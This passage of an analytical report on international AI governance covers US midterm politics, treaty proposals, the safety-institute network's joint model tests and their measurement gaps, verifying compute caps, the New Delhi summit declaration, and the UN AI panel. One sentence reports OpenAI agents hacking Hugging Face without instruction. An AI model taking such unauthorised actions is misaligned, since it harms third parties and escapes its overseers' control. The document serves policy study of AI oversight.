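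In an NBC exit poll, more than half of US voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, Lau and colleagues report. But the question combined the two, and much of the anger about data centres concerns electricity bills and noise, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. A politician could satisfy voters with those complaints without limiting what AI can do. Wiblin, who wants Congress to act, ranks AI fourth or fifth among the issues that drove the midterm result.

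Events may have influenced legislators more than petitions did. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Mynet reports that the incident did much to alert lawmakers. The campaigns may still have mattered because they gave worried legislators a bill to introduce and colleagues who already knew the subject. MIRI hoped its draft treaty would be similarly useful after a crisis.

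### A second route, with more summits

The campaigners still support international meetings. ControlAI's draft would require the British government to seek a worldwide ban with inspections and enforcement, and to host or co-host a ministerial meeting on superintelligence at least every six months, which is more often than the AI summits have met. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that AI safety must be part of Britain's G20 presidency, and that delaying international talks increases the danger. In Canada, a multi-party group of MPs and senators has asked the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban on superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

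PauseAI's early plan was to hold a summit first, in the hope that governments would negotiate a pause once they met. ControlAI wants legislators to act first, by sending ministers to the summit with instructions to seek a ban.

Burnham has adopted the proposal for a forum but not the proposed ban. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants countries to agree that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts should check on developers, and that AI should be kept out of the hands of bad actors. These measures would not necessarily stop a developer from building a more capable model, and the announcement does not describe the compact as a treaty.

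It is unclear how much the 70 parliamentarians influenced Burnham's proposal. They had asked for a G20 initiative less than three months earlier, but Burnham attributed his alarm to the AI Security Institute and to conversations with the heads of AI laboratories. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so he will at least be able to put the proposal to both. But Trump had already written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

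## The network of AI safety institutes as possible treaty verification, 2024–2026

Burnham's compact would have independent experts check on AI developers. His government already employs such experts at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and belongs to an international network of similar bodies (the Network). The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed would put such a network in charge of audits and let it pause development. The institutes could do that job only if they agreed on how to measure models and governments gave them much more access than they have now.

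### How the Network dropped "safety" from its name

The leaders of ten countries and the EU proposed the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Their Seoul Statement of Intent listed possible steps such as exchanging tests, sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents.

The American institute secured access to some models in August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The agreements had no legal force, so either company could later refuse access.

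The Network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had not signed the statement of intent and did not join. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists four priorities:

- research on the risks and abilities of advanced AI
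- common practices for testing, possibly with joint tests
- shared ways of interpreting the results
- help for countries at all levels of development to take part

Each of these comes with the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no institute promised to share any particular result. The statement doesn't mention treaties or inspections.

Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025. The institute would stop working on bias and free speech and concentrate on the most serious risks, according to Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad ‘despierta’*. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from safety.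 The Network had no settled chair from the Paris summit until July, according to slides from Korea AISI.

When the members met in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents better testing as a way to build public trust and so encourage people to adopt AI. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, gave an additional American aim in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), writing that US participation should "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China is still not a member, and the United States is unlikely to invite it given that aim.

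The San Diego meeting produced general principles, such as that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and describe their methods so that others can repeat the work. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also records what the members had not settled, including how much information evaluators should share and whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and released their first detailed guidance, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces.

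### What the institutes learned from testing together

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They chose two easy public tests, because they wanted to compare their methods rather than learn about the model. One contains school maths problems. The other contains questions about short passages, some of which have no answer, to see whether the model makes one up. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

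| Institute | Maths: correct answers | Reading: F1 score | Instructions for the reading test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before correction) | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives.

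The maths scores initially differed by more than five percentage points. The three teams shared their code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted the final answer differently. After they fixed both differences, the gap was 1.6 points.

The American team got a higher reading score because it chose to spend more time writing good instructions. If a treaty banned every model that scored above 80 on this test, Llama would be illegal by the American measurement and legal by the other two. For a dangerous ability, the highest score is probably the most relevant, since criminals can write good instructions too. But a government that wanted its own company's model to pass would have a reason not to try very hard, so a treaty would have to specify how much effort testers must make.

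In February 2025 the Network published tests of two more downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. An AI model graded the answers for safety, and people who knew each language checked the grades and found discrepancies in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Having learned from the pilot, the members agreed on all the prompts for a set of cybersecurity tests before starting, which saved time afterwards. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) warns against treating the results as a sign that either model is safe to release.

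The Network's largest exercise followed in July 2025, when members met in Vancouver and tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, not including the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The two models tested passed about 57% and 35% of the safety checks in their best languages. The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages.

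A second group, led by Britain, gave two models hacking problems. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran these tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may be too low.

Both kinds of error would favour a developer under a treaty, because a lenient judge makes a model look safer than it is and a faulty test makes it look less capable. People can catch some of these errors by reading the logs, but this takes more time as agents take on longer tasks. The exercise also left questions open, so Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) ran a further test of how agents mishandle sensitive data when nobody is trying to trick them.

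The 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), deals mainly with tests that software can grade. Evaluators should compare a sample of the automated grades with human judgements, and should put effort into drawing out a model's abilities so that they do not underestimate it. This is useful advice, but the guidance leaves out:

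- tests of agents
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- measurements of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't
- how to interpret any of the results

The ministers at Seoul in 2024 wanted thresholds for models that could evade human control or help people acquire chemical or biological weapons. Evaluators would need most of the missing methods to apply them. The Network may cover those methods later, and it plans to give agents particular attention next.

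### What checking a treaty would involve

Testing models is only one part of verification, and a treaty that capped training computation might need little of it. Inspectors would first have to find the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite images and site visits, on which MIRI's draft also relies, as well as suppliers' records, since a data centre needs many specialised parts other than AI chips. It also suggests copying the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks on the design of nuclear facilities. A similar check on a data centre could reveal a hidden room full of chips.

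Some of these methods work less well if a developer spreads its training over many small sites. Whistleblowers would still be useful, as would records that track each chip from the factory to its current owner.

Inspectors would also have to confirm how much computation a training run used. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model trains on. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta says it used about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters, but outsiders have to take Meta's word for the number of tokens. The scores from the Network's pilot would not have exposed a false figure.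 A model that did suspiciously well for its declared training might simply have had better data or algorithms.

Inspectors can use the hardware to calculate an upper bound on the amount of computation. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at full speed, so 1,000 of them can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 in 30 days. That is more than twice MIRI's limit for a single training run, but the owner might have spent the month running existing models for customers. To check, inspectors could examine the training records. They could also pick a stretch of the declared work at random, repeat it on chips they trust and compare the results. Results can differ slightly from one set of chips to another even when the owner has not cheated, so the parties would have to agree beforehand how large a difference counts as evidence of cheating.

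All this requires people on site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors who check a data centre's total computing power and read the records of large training runs. Under the strictest arrangement, they would stay there permanently to catch tampering, and others might monitor chip factories. The study cites as precedent an arms-control treaty that allows a limited number of inspections, in which inspectors count the re-entry vehicles on missiles and the nuclear weapons on bombers. Counting chips is similar, but inspectors would also need to know what the chips are computing, which is hard to tell from outside a data centre.

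Better technology might eventually make some visits unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that many of the ideal tools are not yet feasible, but argues that physical access can often replace them. A treaty could therefore take effect before the tools are ready if governments admitted more inspectors in the meantime.

More access makes secrets harder to protect, because inspectors from a rival government would remember the training code they read. One alternative is a sealed computer on site that examines the code and reports only whether the code complies. Both sides would have to trust the computer, but each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

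Finally, a treaty would need a way to settle disputes. When the three institutes disagreed about Llama's maths score, they read one another's logs until they found the reason. This worked because none of them had much to lose from a corrected score. A government accused of hiding a training run might refuse to hand over the logs or blame the inspectors' methods. The treaty would therefore need deadlines for producing evidence and a body that could rule against a party without its consent. MIRI's 2025 agreement lacks such a body for the United States and China.

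### What the institutes can check now

Only one of these tasks resembles what the institutes do at present:

| Task | The institutes' position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Find chips and data centres | No role |
| Confirm how much computation a run used | Not part of the joint tests |
| Inspect sites | No right of entry through the Network |
| Test what a model can do | Yes, generally with the developer's consent |
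| Protect secrets | Advice on what evaluators should publish, but no rules for foreign inspectors |
| Settle disputes | Informal comparison of code and logs |
| Report violations | No duty to tell other members |

The EU's AI Office is a partial exception because it enforces the AI Act. But its legal powers come from that law, not the Network, and don't extend to a model that a company trains in California or Beijing and never offers in Europe.

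The one task that the institutes can perform is testing a finished or nearly finished model, usually shortly before its release. If a treaty banned the training run itself, the violation would already have happened by then. The institutes also test only the models that developers bring them, so a company could hide a dangerous model by not mentioning it.

Consent can also be withdrawn quickly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The restriction ended after 17 days. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* described the change as a sign that the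 Trump administration was softening towards international safety work. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was more cautious, telling Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

The episode is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build treaty verification on the Network as it stands, because inspectors cannot verify much if the government they are inspecting can make them leave. Britain lost access because of a request from Washington, even though it is a close American ally and the Network's coordinator.

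The American institute recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* gives $15 million, or about a sixth. In October the government was planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

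Critics told the Associated Press that this could politicise the centre's findings. Under a treaty, politicisation would matter most when the centre vouched for American companies, because China would have little reason to believe a report that White House staff could edit. It would matter less when Americans inspected Chinese sites, since each side would expect the other's inspectors to work for their own government.

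Even if the members invited China to join the Network, it would have no obvious body to represent it. Delo reports that several Chinese ministries and agencies share responsibility for AI, and that some lack the technical skill to assess the most advanced models. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to companies' models. But the Chinese government has far more power over its companies than the American government has over its own, so it could probably create a testing body quickly.

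### Whether shared measurement leads towards a treaty

Supporters of the Network argue that governments need common measurements before they can agree on rules. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares the present situation to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests. She calls the Network one of the summits' most tangible results and wants its institutes to work with the UN's new scientific panel.

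This argument is strong for a treaty that depends on what models can do. In the pilot, three friendly governments tested the same model and got scores almost ten points apart. Rivals who discovered such a gap only after signing would accuse each other of cheating. The Network found the problem before any treaty depended on the scores, and then improved its procedure. But the argument hardly applies to a cap on training computation. Inspectors can count chips and check training records without agreeing on how to score a model, so governments that wanted such a cap would not have to wait for the Network.

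The new names are weak evidence for the opposing view that governments are moving away from safety. When Britain's institute dropped "Safety" from its name, it kept working on the most serious risks, which are the ones a treaty would address. The Network, whose first joint test was of school maths, had not promised inspections under its old name either.

Changes in the institutes' work are more informative. The American centre helped lead the pilot in 2024, but was not listed as a participant in the largest exercise eight months later. It then stopped publishing its own findings. The Network also wrote its first guidance for companies and other outside evaluators, to support "confident adoption" of AI. The guidance could still improve the science, but its purpose is different from detecting treaty violations by governments.

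Other governments are still interested in testing. In November 2026 several of them joined seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in supporting a French appeal for independent evaluations covering misuse and loss of control. Burnham offered UK AISI's help. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties, so the institutes would still depend on the companies' goodwill.

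The institutes could work on some of the gaps in the table before any treaty exists, though more of the same testing would not fill them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI take on a neglected research area such as verification, together with ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research. They think UK AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. The institute could begin by asking the owner of a British data centre to hide a training run, which the institute's researchers would then try to find.

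## New Delhi, February 2026: a declaration that the main powers signed

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the joint declaration, the first time since Bletchley that the three had endorsed the same summit declaration. The text does not contain the word "safety", which the institutes' network had dropped from its name two months before the summit.

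### What India wanted

Abhishek Singh, who runs the Indian government's AI programme and was one of the main organisers, described three goals for the summit in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published a week before the event. Countries would discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, India would present itself as a supplier of AI services to the world, and developing countries would get easier access to computing power, data and algorithms. Seven working groups, which the organisers called chakras, covered subjects from scientific research to energy use.

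Singh said the safety of frontier models remained "on the table", but added that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that, over two years, the worst had not come true. The lack of a disaster so far is a poor reason to move on, because the Bletchley warning also covered models more capable than any that existed in 2023. In the week before Singh's interview appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI both warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

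The summit was by far the largest of the four. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000 and describes the event as more like a trade show than a policy conference. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $110 billion over seven years and $100 billion by 2035, respectively. Most of that money would probably arrive after the two-year period Vaishnaw described.

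Few Chinese participants came. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described China as "all but absent" and noted that the summit fell during the week of Chinese New Year. A participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". China could still endorse the declaration without a large delegation, but American and Chinese officials had little chance to discuss frontier AI in person, which researchers had considered one of the main reasons to continue the series.

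### Two promises from the companies

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all spoke to a hall that was more than half empty because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world might be only a couple of years from early forms of superintelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, could arrive within five years.

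The companies' official promises dealt with other matters. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced, leading developers and several Indian firms agreed to do two things:

- publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their AI systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity
- improve the testing of AI in languages and cultures that developers have neglected, especially those of developing countries

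Singh had wanted the usage data so that governments could plan how to retrain workers. The promise on languages could also make models safer, since the institutes' joint tests had found that automated graders were less reliable in languages with little training data. But unlike the Seoul pledge, neither promise includes a threshold or a condition for stopping, so a company could keep both while training any model it liked.

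Nolan quotes two opposite reactions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the loss of human control over AI, thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would start a process leading to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. Brakel's point is more useful for judging the summit, because Russell's hope was about later meetings.

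### The seven pillars

The declaration follows the seven working groups. This table is based on the full text in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026):

| Pillar | What the endorsers favour | Voluntary initiative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable computing and internet access | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption, including of open-source AI | Global AI Impact Commons, to help countries copy successful uses |
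| Secure and trusted AI | Secure, trustworthy and robust systems | Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices |
| Science | More research infrastructure and collaboration | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Better access to knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging lessons |
| Human capital | AI skills for workers and officials | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
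| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy | Guiding principles and a playbook on infrastructure |

None of the initiatives requires anything of the endorsers. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text. For most of the initiatives, the endorsers only "take note", a phrase that in United Nations usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval. At Bletchley, governments had used the firmer verb "resolve" four times. The closest the endorsers came to a promise in New Delhi was that they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", which is so vague that it is hard to see how a government could break it.

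The declaration's third pillar comes closest to addressing safety. Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026) cites it as proof that India had not abandoned the earlier summits' concerns, but had given them lower priority than the question of who gets to take part in AI. But the endorsers never state what the security measures are meant to prevent. They recognise the importance of "security in AI systems", which could mean little more than protection against hackers, and favour industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that enable innovation.

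According to Transformer, the working group on safe and trusted AI, co-chaired by Brazil and Japan, was supposed to produce a "global governance framework for AI" and the Trusted AI Commons. The declaration mentions the Commons and an accompanying "voluntary guidance note", but no governance framework.

The declaration is as weak on India's own priorities, including access to AI, as it is on safety. For many countries, the cost of computing power and the lack of reliable internet or trained workers are more pressing problems than superintelligence. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told Perrigo that she liked a summit at which it was credible to talk about happiness and welfare. But no government used the declaration to promise money or chips to a poorer country. Nolan points out that the text also does not address the fact that the United States and China control roughly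 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

### From 88 endorsers to 91

Reported numbers of endorsers differ, mainly because governments kept joining. On Friday 20 February, Vaishnaw expected at least 70. The declaration came out late the next day with 88, according to the public broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026). The endorsers were 86 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency.

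Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next few days. India announced the new total of 91 on 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). This is the latest official figure. A Chinese-language article by 天天值得买, *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026), still used this figure on 28 June.

Some of the other figures come from counting the same endorsers differently. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, which is the final list without IFAD. The Embassy of India, Belgrade lists 89 names because its copy includes Bangladesh but not the last two countries. Millennium Post's *AI for All* (2026) puts the number of countries that took part in the summit at about 118, so around 30 of them had not endorsed the declaration.

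### Why the United States signed

The American delegation's main public statements do not explain the decision. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser who led the delegation, spoke on the Friday, a day before the declaration came out. He did not mention it in his speech, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) does not mention it either.

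Both are clear about what the administration would not accept. Kratsios told the other delegations, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", and that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts out developing countries. He doubted that the summits' change of theme from safety to action to impact was much more than cosmetic, because he thought too many international forums still had an atmosphere of fear. He also advised governments against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts, although the text his own government endorsed a day later fits that description.

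The wording of the declaration offers a better explanation than the speech. In Paris, American officials had reportedly disliked references to the UN, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Paris statement mentions the UN several times, as well as human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and sustainability. None of these appears in the New Delhi text, although it does acknowledge AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources. The word "governance" is also absent. The text instead includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty", the main theme of Kratsios's speech. It is unclear whether Indian negotiators left these subjects out to win over Washington, but the omissions left the Trump administration very little to reject.

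The United States also had commercial and diplomatic reasons to please its host. Kratsios had come to promote the American AI Exports Program, which helps other countries buy American chips, cloud services and models. He announced new sources of finance for buyers and a Tech Prosperity Corps, which would send technically trained volunteers to help them use the technology. A declaration favouring wider adoption of AI suited that purpose. During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. In The Tribune's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration we say no to weaponised dependency*, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented it as free people joining forces.

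Brookings suggests that the signature might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration rejects binding rules. That is possible, but a government that wanted no cooperation on AI risk could have signed the same text. The speech is much better evidence of the American position on a binding limit.

Britain's signature is harder to explain. Its government refused to sign in Paris, complaining that the text was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security. The New Delhi text mentions neither subject, so Britain must have judged it by a different standard or had other reasons for refusing in Paris.

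### The texts of the four summits

The next table compares the joint texts from all four summits. Seoul has two rows because leaders and ministers agreed separate documents. The word counts come from the official texts published by the UK Government for Bletchley and for the Seoul leaders (*Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, 2024), the Australian Government for the Seoul ministers, the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) for Paris and the Indian embassy for New Delhi. The counts leave out titles, headings and lists of signatories, and "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based". The number of endorsers includes international organisations.

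| Text | Endorsers | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Catastrophic" | Names loss of control? | Duty or deadline | US, UK and China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 29 | 18 | 12 | 1 | Yes | No duty; meet again in 2024 | All three |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 11 | 4 | 8 | 0 | No | None | US and UK |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 28 | 22 | 20 | 0 | Yes | No duty; aim to propose risk thresholds before Paris | US and UK |
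| Paris, 2025 | 60 | 1 | 4 | 0 | No | None | China |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | None | All three |

The New Delhi declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety", as Anda Bologa noted for CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States. Nor does it use "safe", "harm" or "danger". The Seoul leaders' text is shorter and uses "safety" eight times, so length does not explain the omission.

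Bologa also describes New Delhi as the culmination of a gradual shift already under way at Seoul. The counts fit that account less well, because the sharp drop in writing about risk came between Seoul and Paris. The Seoul leaders wrote less about risk than governments had at Bletchley, but the ministers wrote more and described loss of control in greater detail.

The number of endorsers rose as the content weakened, at least after Seoul. CEPA attributes the wide support in New Delhi to the text's weak demands, since it creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. But a small group did not guarantee a strong text, as the Seoul leaders were the smallest group in the table and named neither loss of control nor any deadline. The United States and China had both endorsed the serious warning at Bletchley, so the presence of both countries did not rule one out.

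Word counts are a crude measure, because a text could use "risk" twenty times and propose nothing, and some governments, including Britain's, now prefer "security" for dangers they used to discuss as safety. A subject's complete absence is more informative than the difference between 12 mentions and 20. The New Delhi declaration describes no danger from frontier models under any name.

Governments' joint statements also differ from their beliefs. Shortly before the summit, Britain released the second *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio presented in New Delhi. Officials who read it may have left more worried than their declaration suggests. The table records what governments were willing to endorse together, which is closer to what a treaty would need but isn't a national position.

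The column on duties shows no decline because the summits never created any duties. Between 2023 and 2026 they dropped a shared warning about extreme risk and the beginnings of a plan to define that risk, but they had never set a legal limit or even negotiated one.

### Who signed what

Only 18 countries and the EU endorsed a text at every summit, if the ministers' statement is counted as the Seoul text. They include France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. Including New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley Declaration late, would bring the number to 19. The United States and Britain are not among them because they did not endorse the Paris text, and China is not because it did not endorse the Seoul one. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, therefore both signed only at the first and fourth summits.

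Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi one. They included the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia, five of the six Bletchley countries that had not endorsed the Paris statement. Of the 89 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text, 33 had endorsed none of the earlier ones, going by the Canadian list for Paris. Russia and Iran are among these newcomers, so the list includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. Governments that are or have recently been at war with each other rarely agree on much, so their shared endorsement suggests that the text required little of them.

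Some observers think the longer list of signatories matters little for frontier AI. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Perrigo that development is so concentrated in the United States, and to a lesser extent China, that nothing forces either country to join a global conversation. Lucia Velasco, speaking to Transformer, asked what incentive an AI superpower would have to discuss national security with a country that has no frontier developers.

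Their argument is sound for negotiating a limit, but enforcing one would need other countries' help. The newcomers also had little say in the earlier warnings. Niki Iliadis, one of the organisers of the Red Lines call, told Transformer that people working on AI safety had not done a good job of bringing developing countries into the discussion. These countries took part in the New Delhi summit but had no text on extreme risk to consider there.

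### Four hosts or one trend?

Each host chose its own theme and guests. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and invited a small group to discuss frontier models. France wanted investment and public interest AI, while India wanted access for developing countries and customers for its own industry. The four texts in the table would probably have differed even if no government had changed its view of the danger.

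Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and co-chaired the one in Seoul, and both produced warnings about loss of control. India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting the one in New Delhi, and neither produced such warnings. This overlap makes the change look even more like a result of who was in charge.

However, the American government also changed between Seoul and Paris. President Trump took office in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration openly wanted to move the discussion away from safety. A British host in 2025 might have failed to get American support for another Bletchley text, however well drafted. The overlap between hosts and the change of president fit the table equally well, and four meetings are too few to separate their effects.

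India's record suggests that the host mattered a good deal. India endorsed warnings about losing control of AI when other governments proposed them, in the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, but it proposed something else when it set the agenda itself.

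## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2024–2026

Each of the four AI summits depended on a host who chose the theme and the guests. Over the same years, the United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) assesses research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is an annual meeting of governments, companies and civil society. Together they could give governments a shared account of the danger and a regular place to discuss it, but neither can limit what anyone builds.

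### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

Governments promised to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to its Pact for the Future. According to the United Nations, the panel was meant to give international discussions the best available evidence. That November, the Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead negotiations on the details, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

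Negotiators disagreed about how independent the Panel should be from governments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to guide the Panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The final text is closer to what the richer countries wanted. Governments may nominate candidates, but the secretary-general draws up the list of members, who serve in a personal capacity.

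The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325. The European Union welcomed the consensus. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" without giving up its core priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Those priorities were help with building AI capacity and a real part in AI governance. The bloc did not list limits on frontier AI among them.

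### What the two bodies may do

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Panel 40 members with three-year terms. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel writes one summary report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The summary report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel could report how well a compute threshold tracks a model's dangerous abilities, but it could not advise governments to adopt one.

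Both bodies must keep to the "non-military domain". The Panel has read this strictly, leaving out autonomous weapons and any military aspect of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants a binding limit on frontier AI, since a limit that exempted armed forces would be easy to evade. Miotti's draft treaty, for example, would cover both military and civilian systems. A government that suspected its rival of a secret military training run would have to raise the matter elsewhere.

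The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. The Assembly describes it as a "platform to discuss international cooperation" and share lessons, with the aim of using AI for development and closing digital divides. Safe AI is one of seven listed topics, which also include human rights and open-source software. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. The resolution does not provide for delegates to negotiate or adopt anything at the meeting.

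The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. At that review the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue.

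The Assembly told the secretary-general to support both bodies from existing resources and invited donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund have supported the Panel's work so far.

### The vote on the Panel's members

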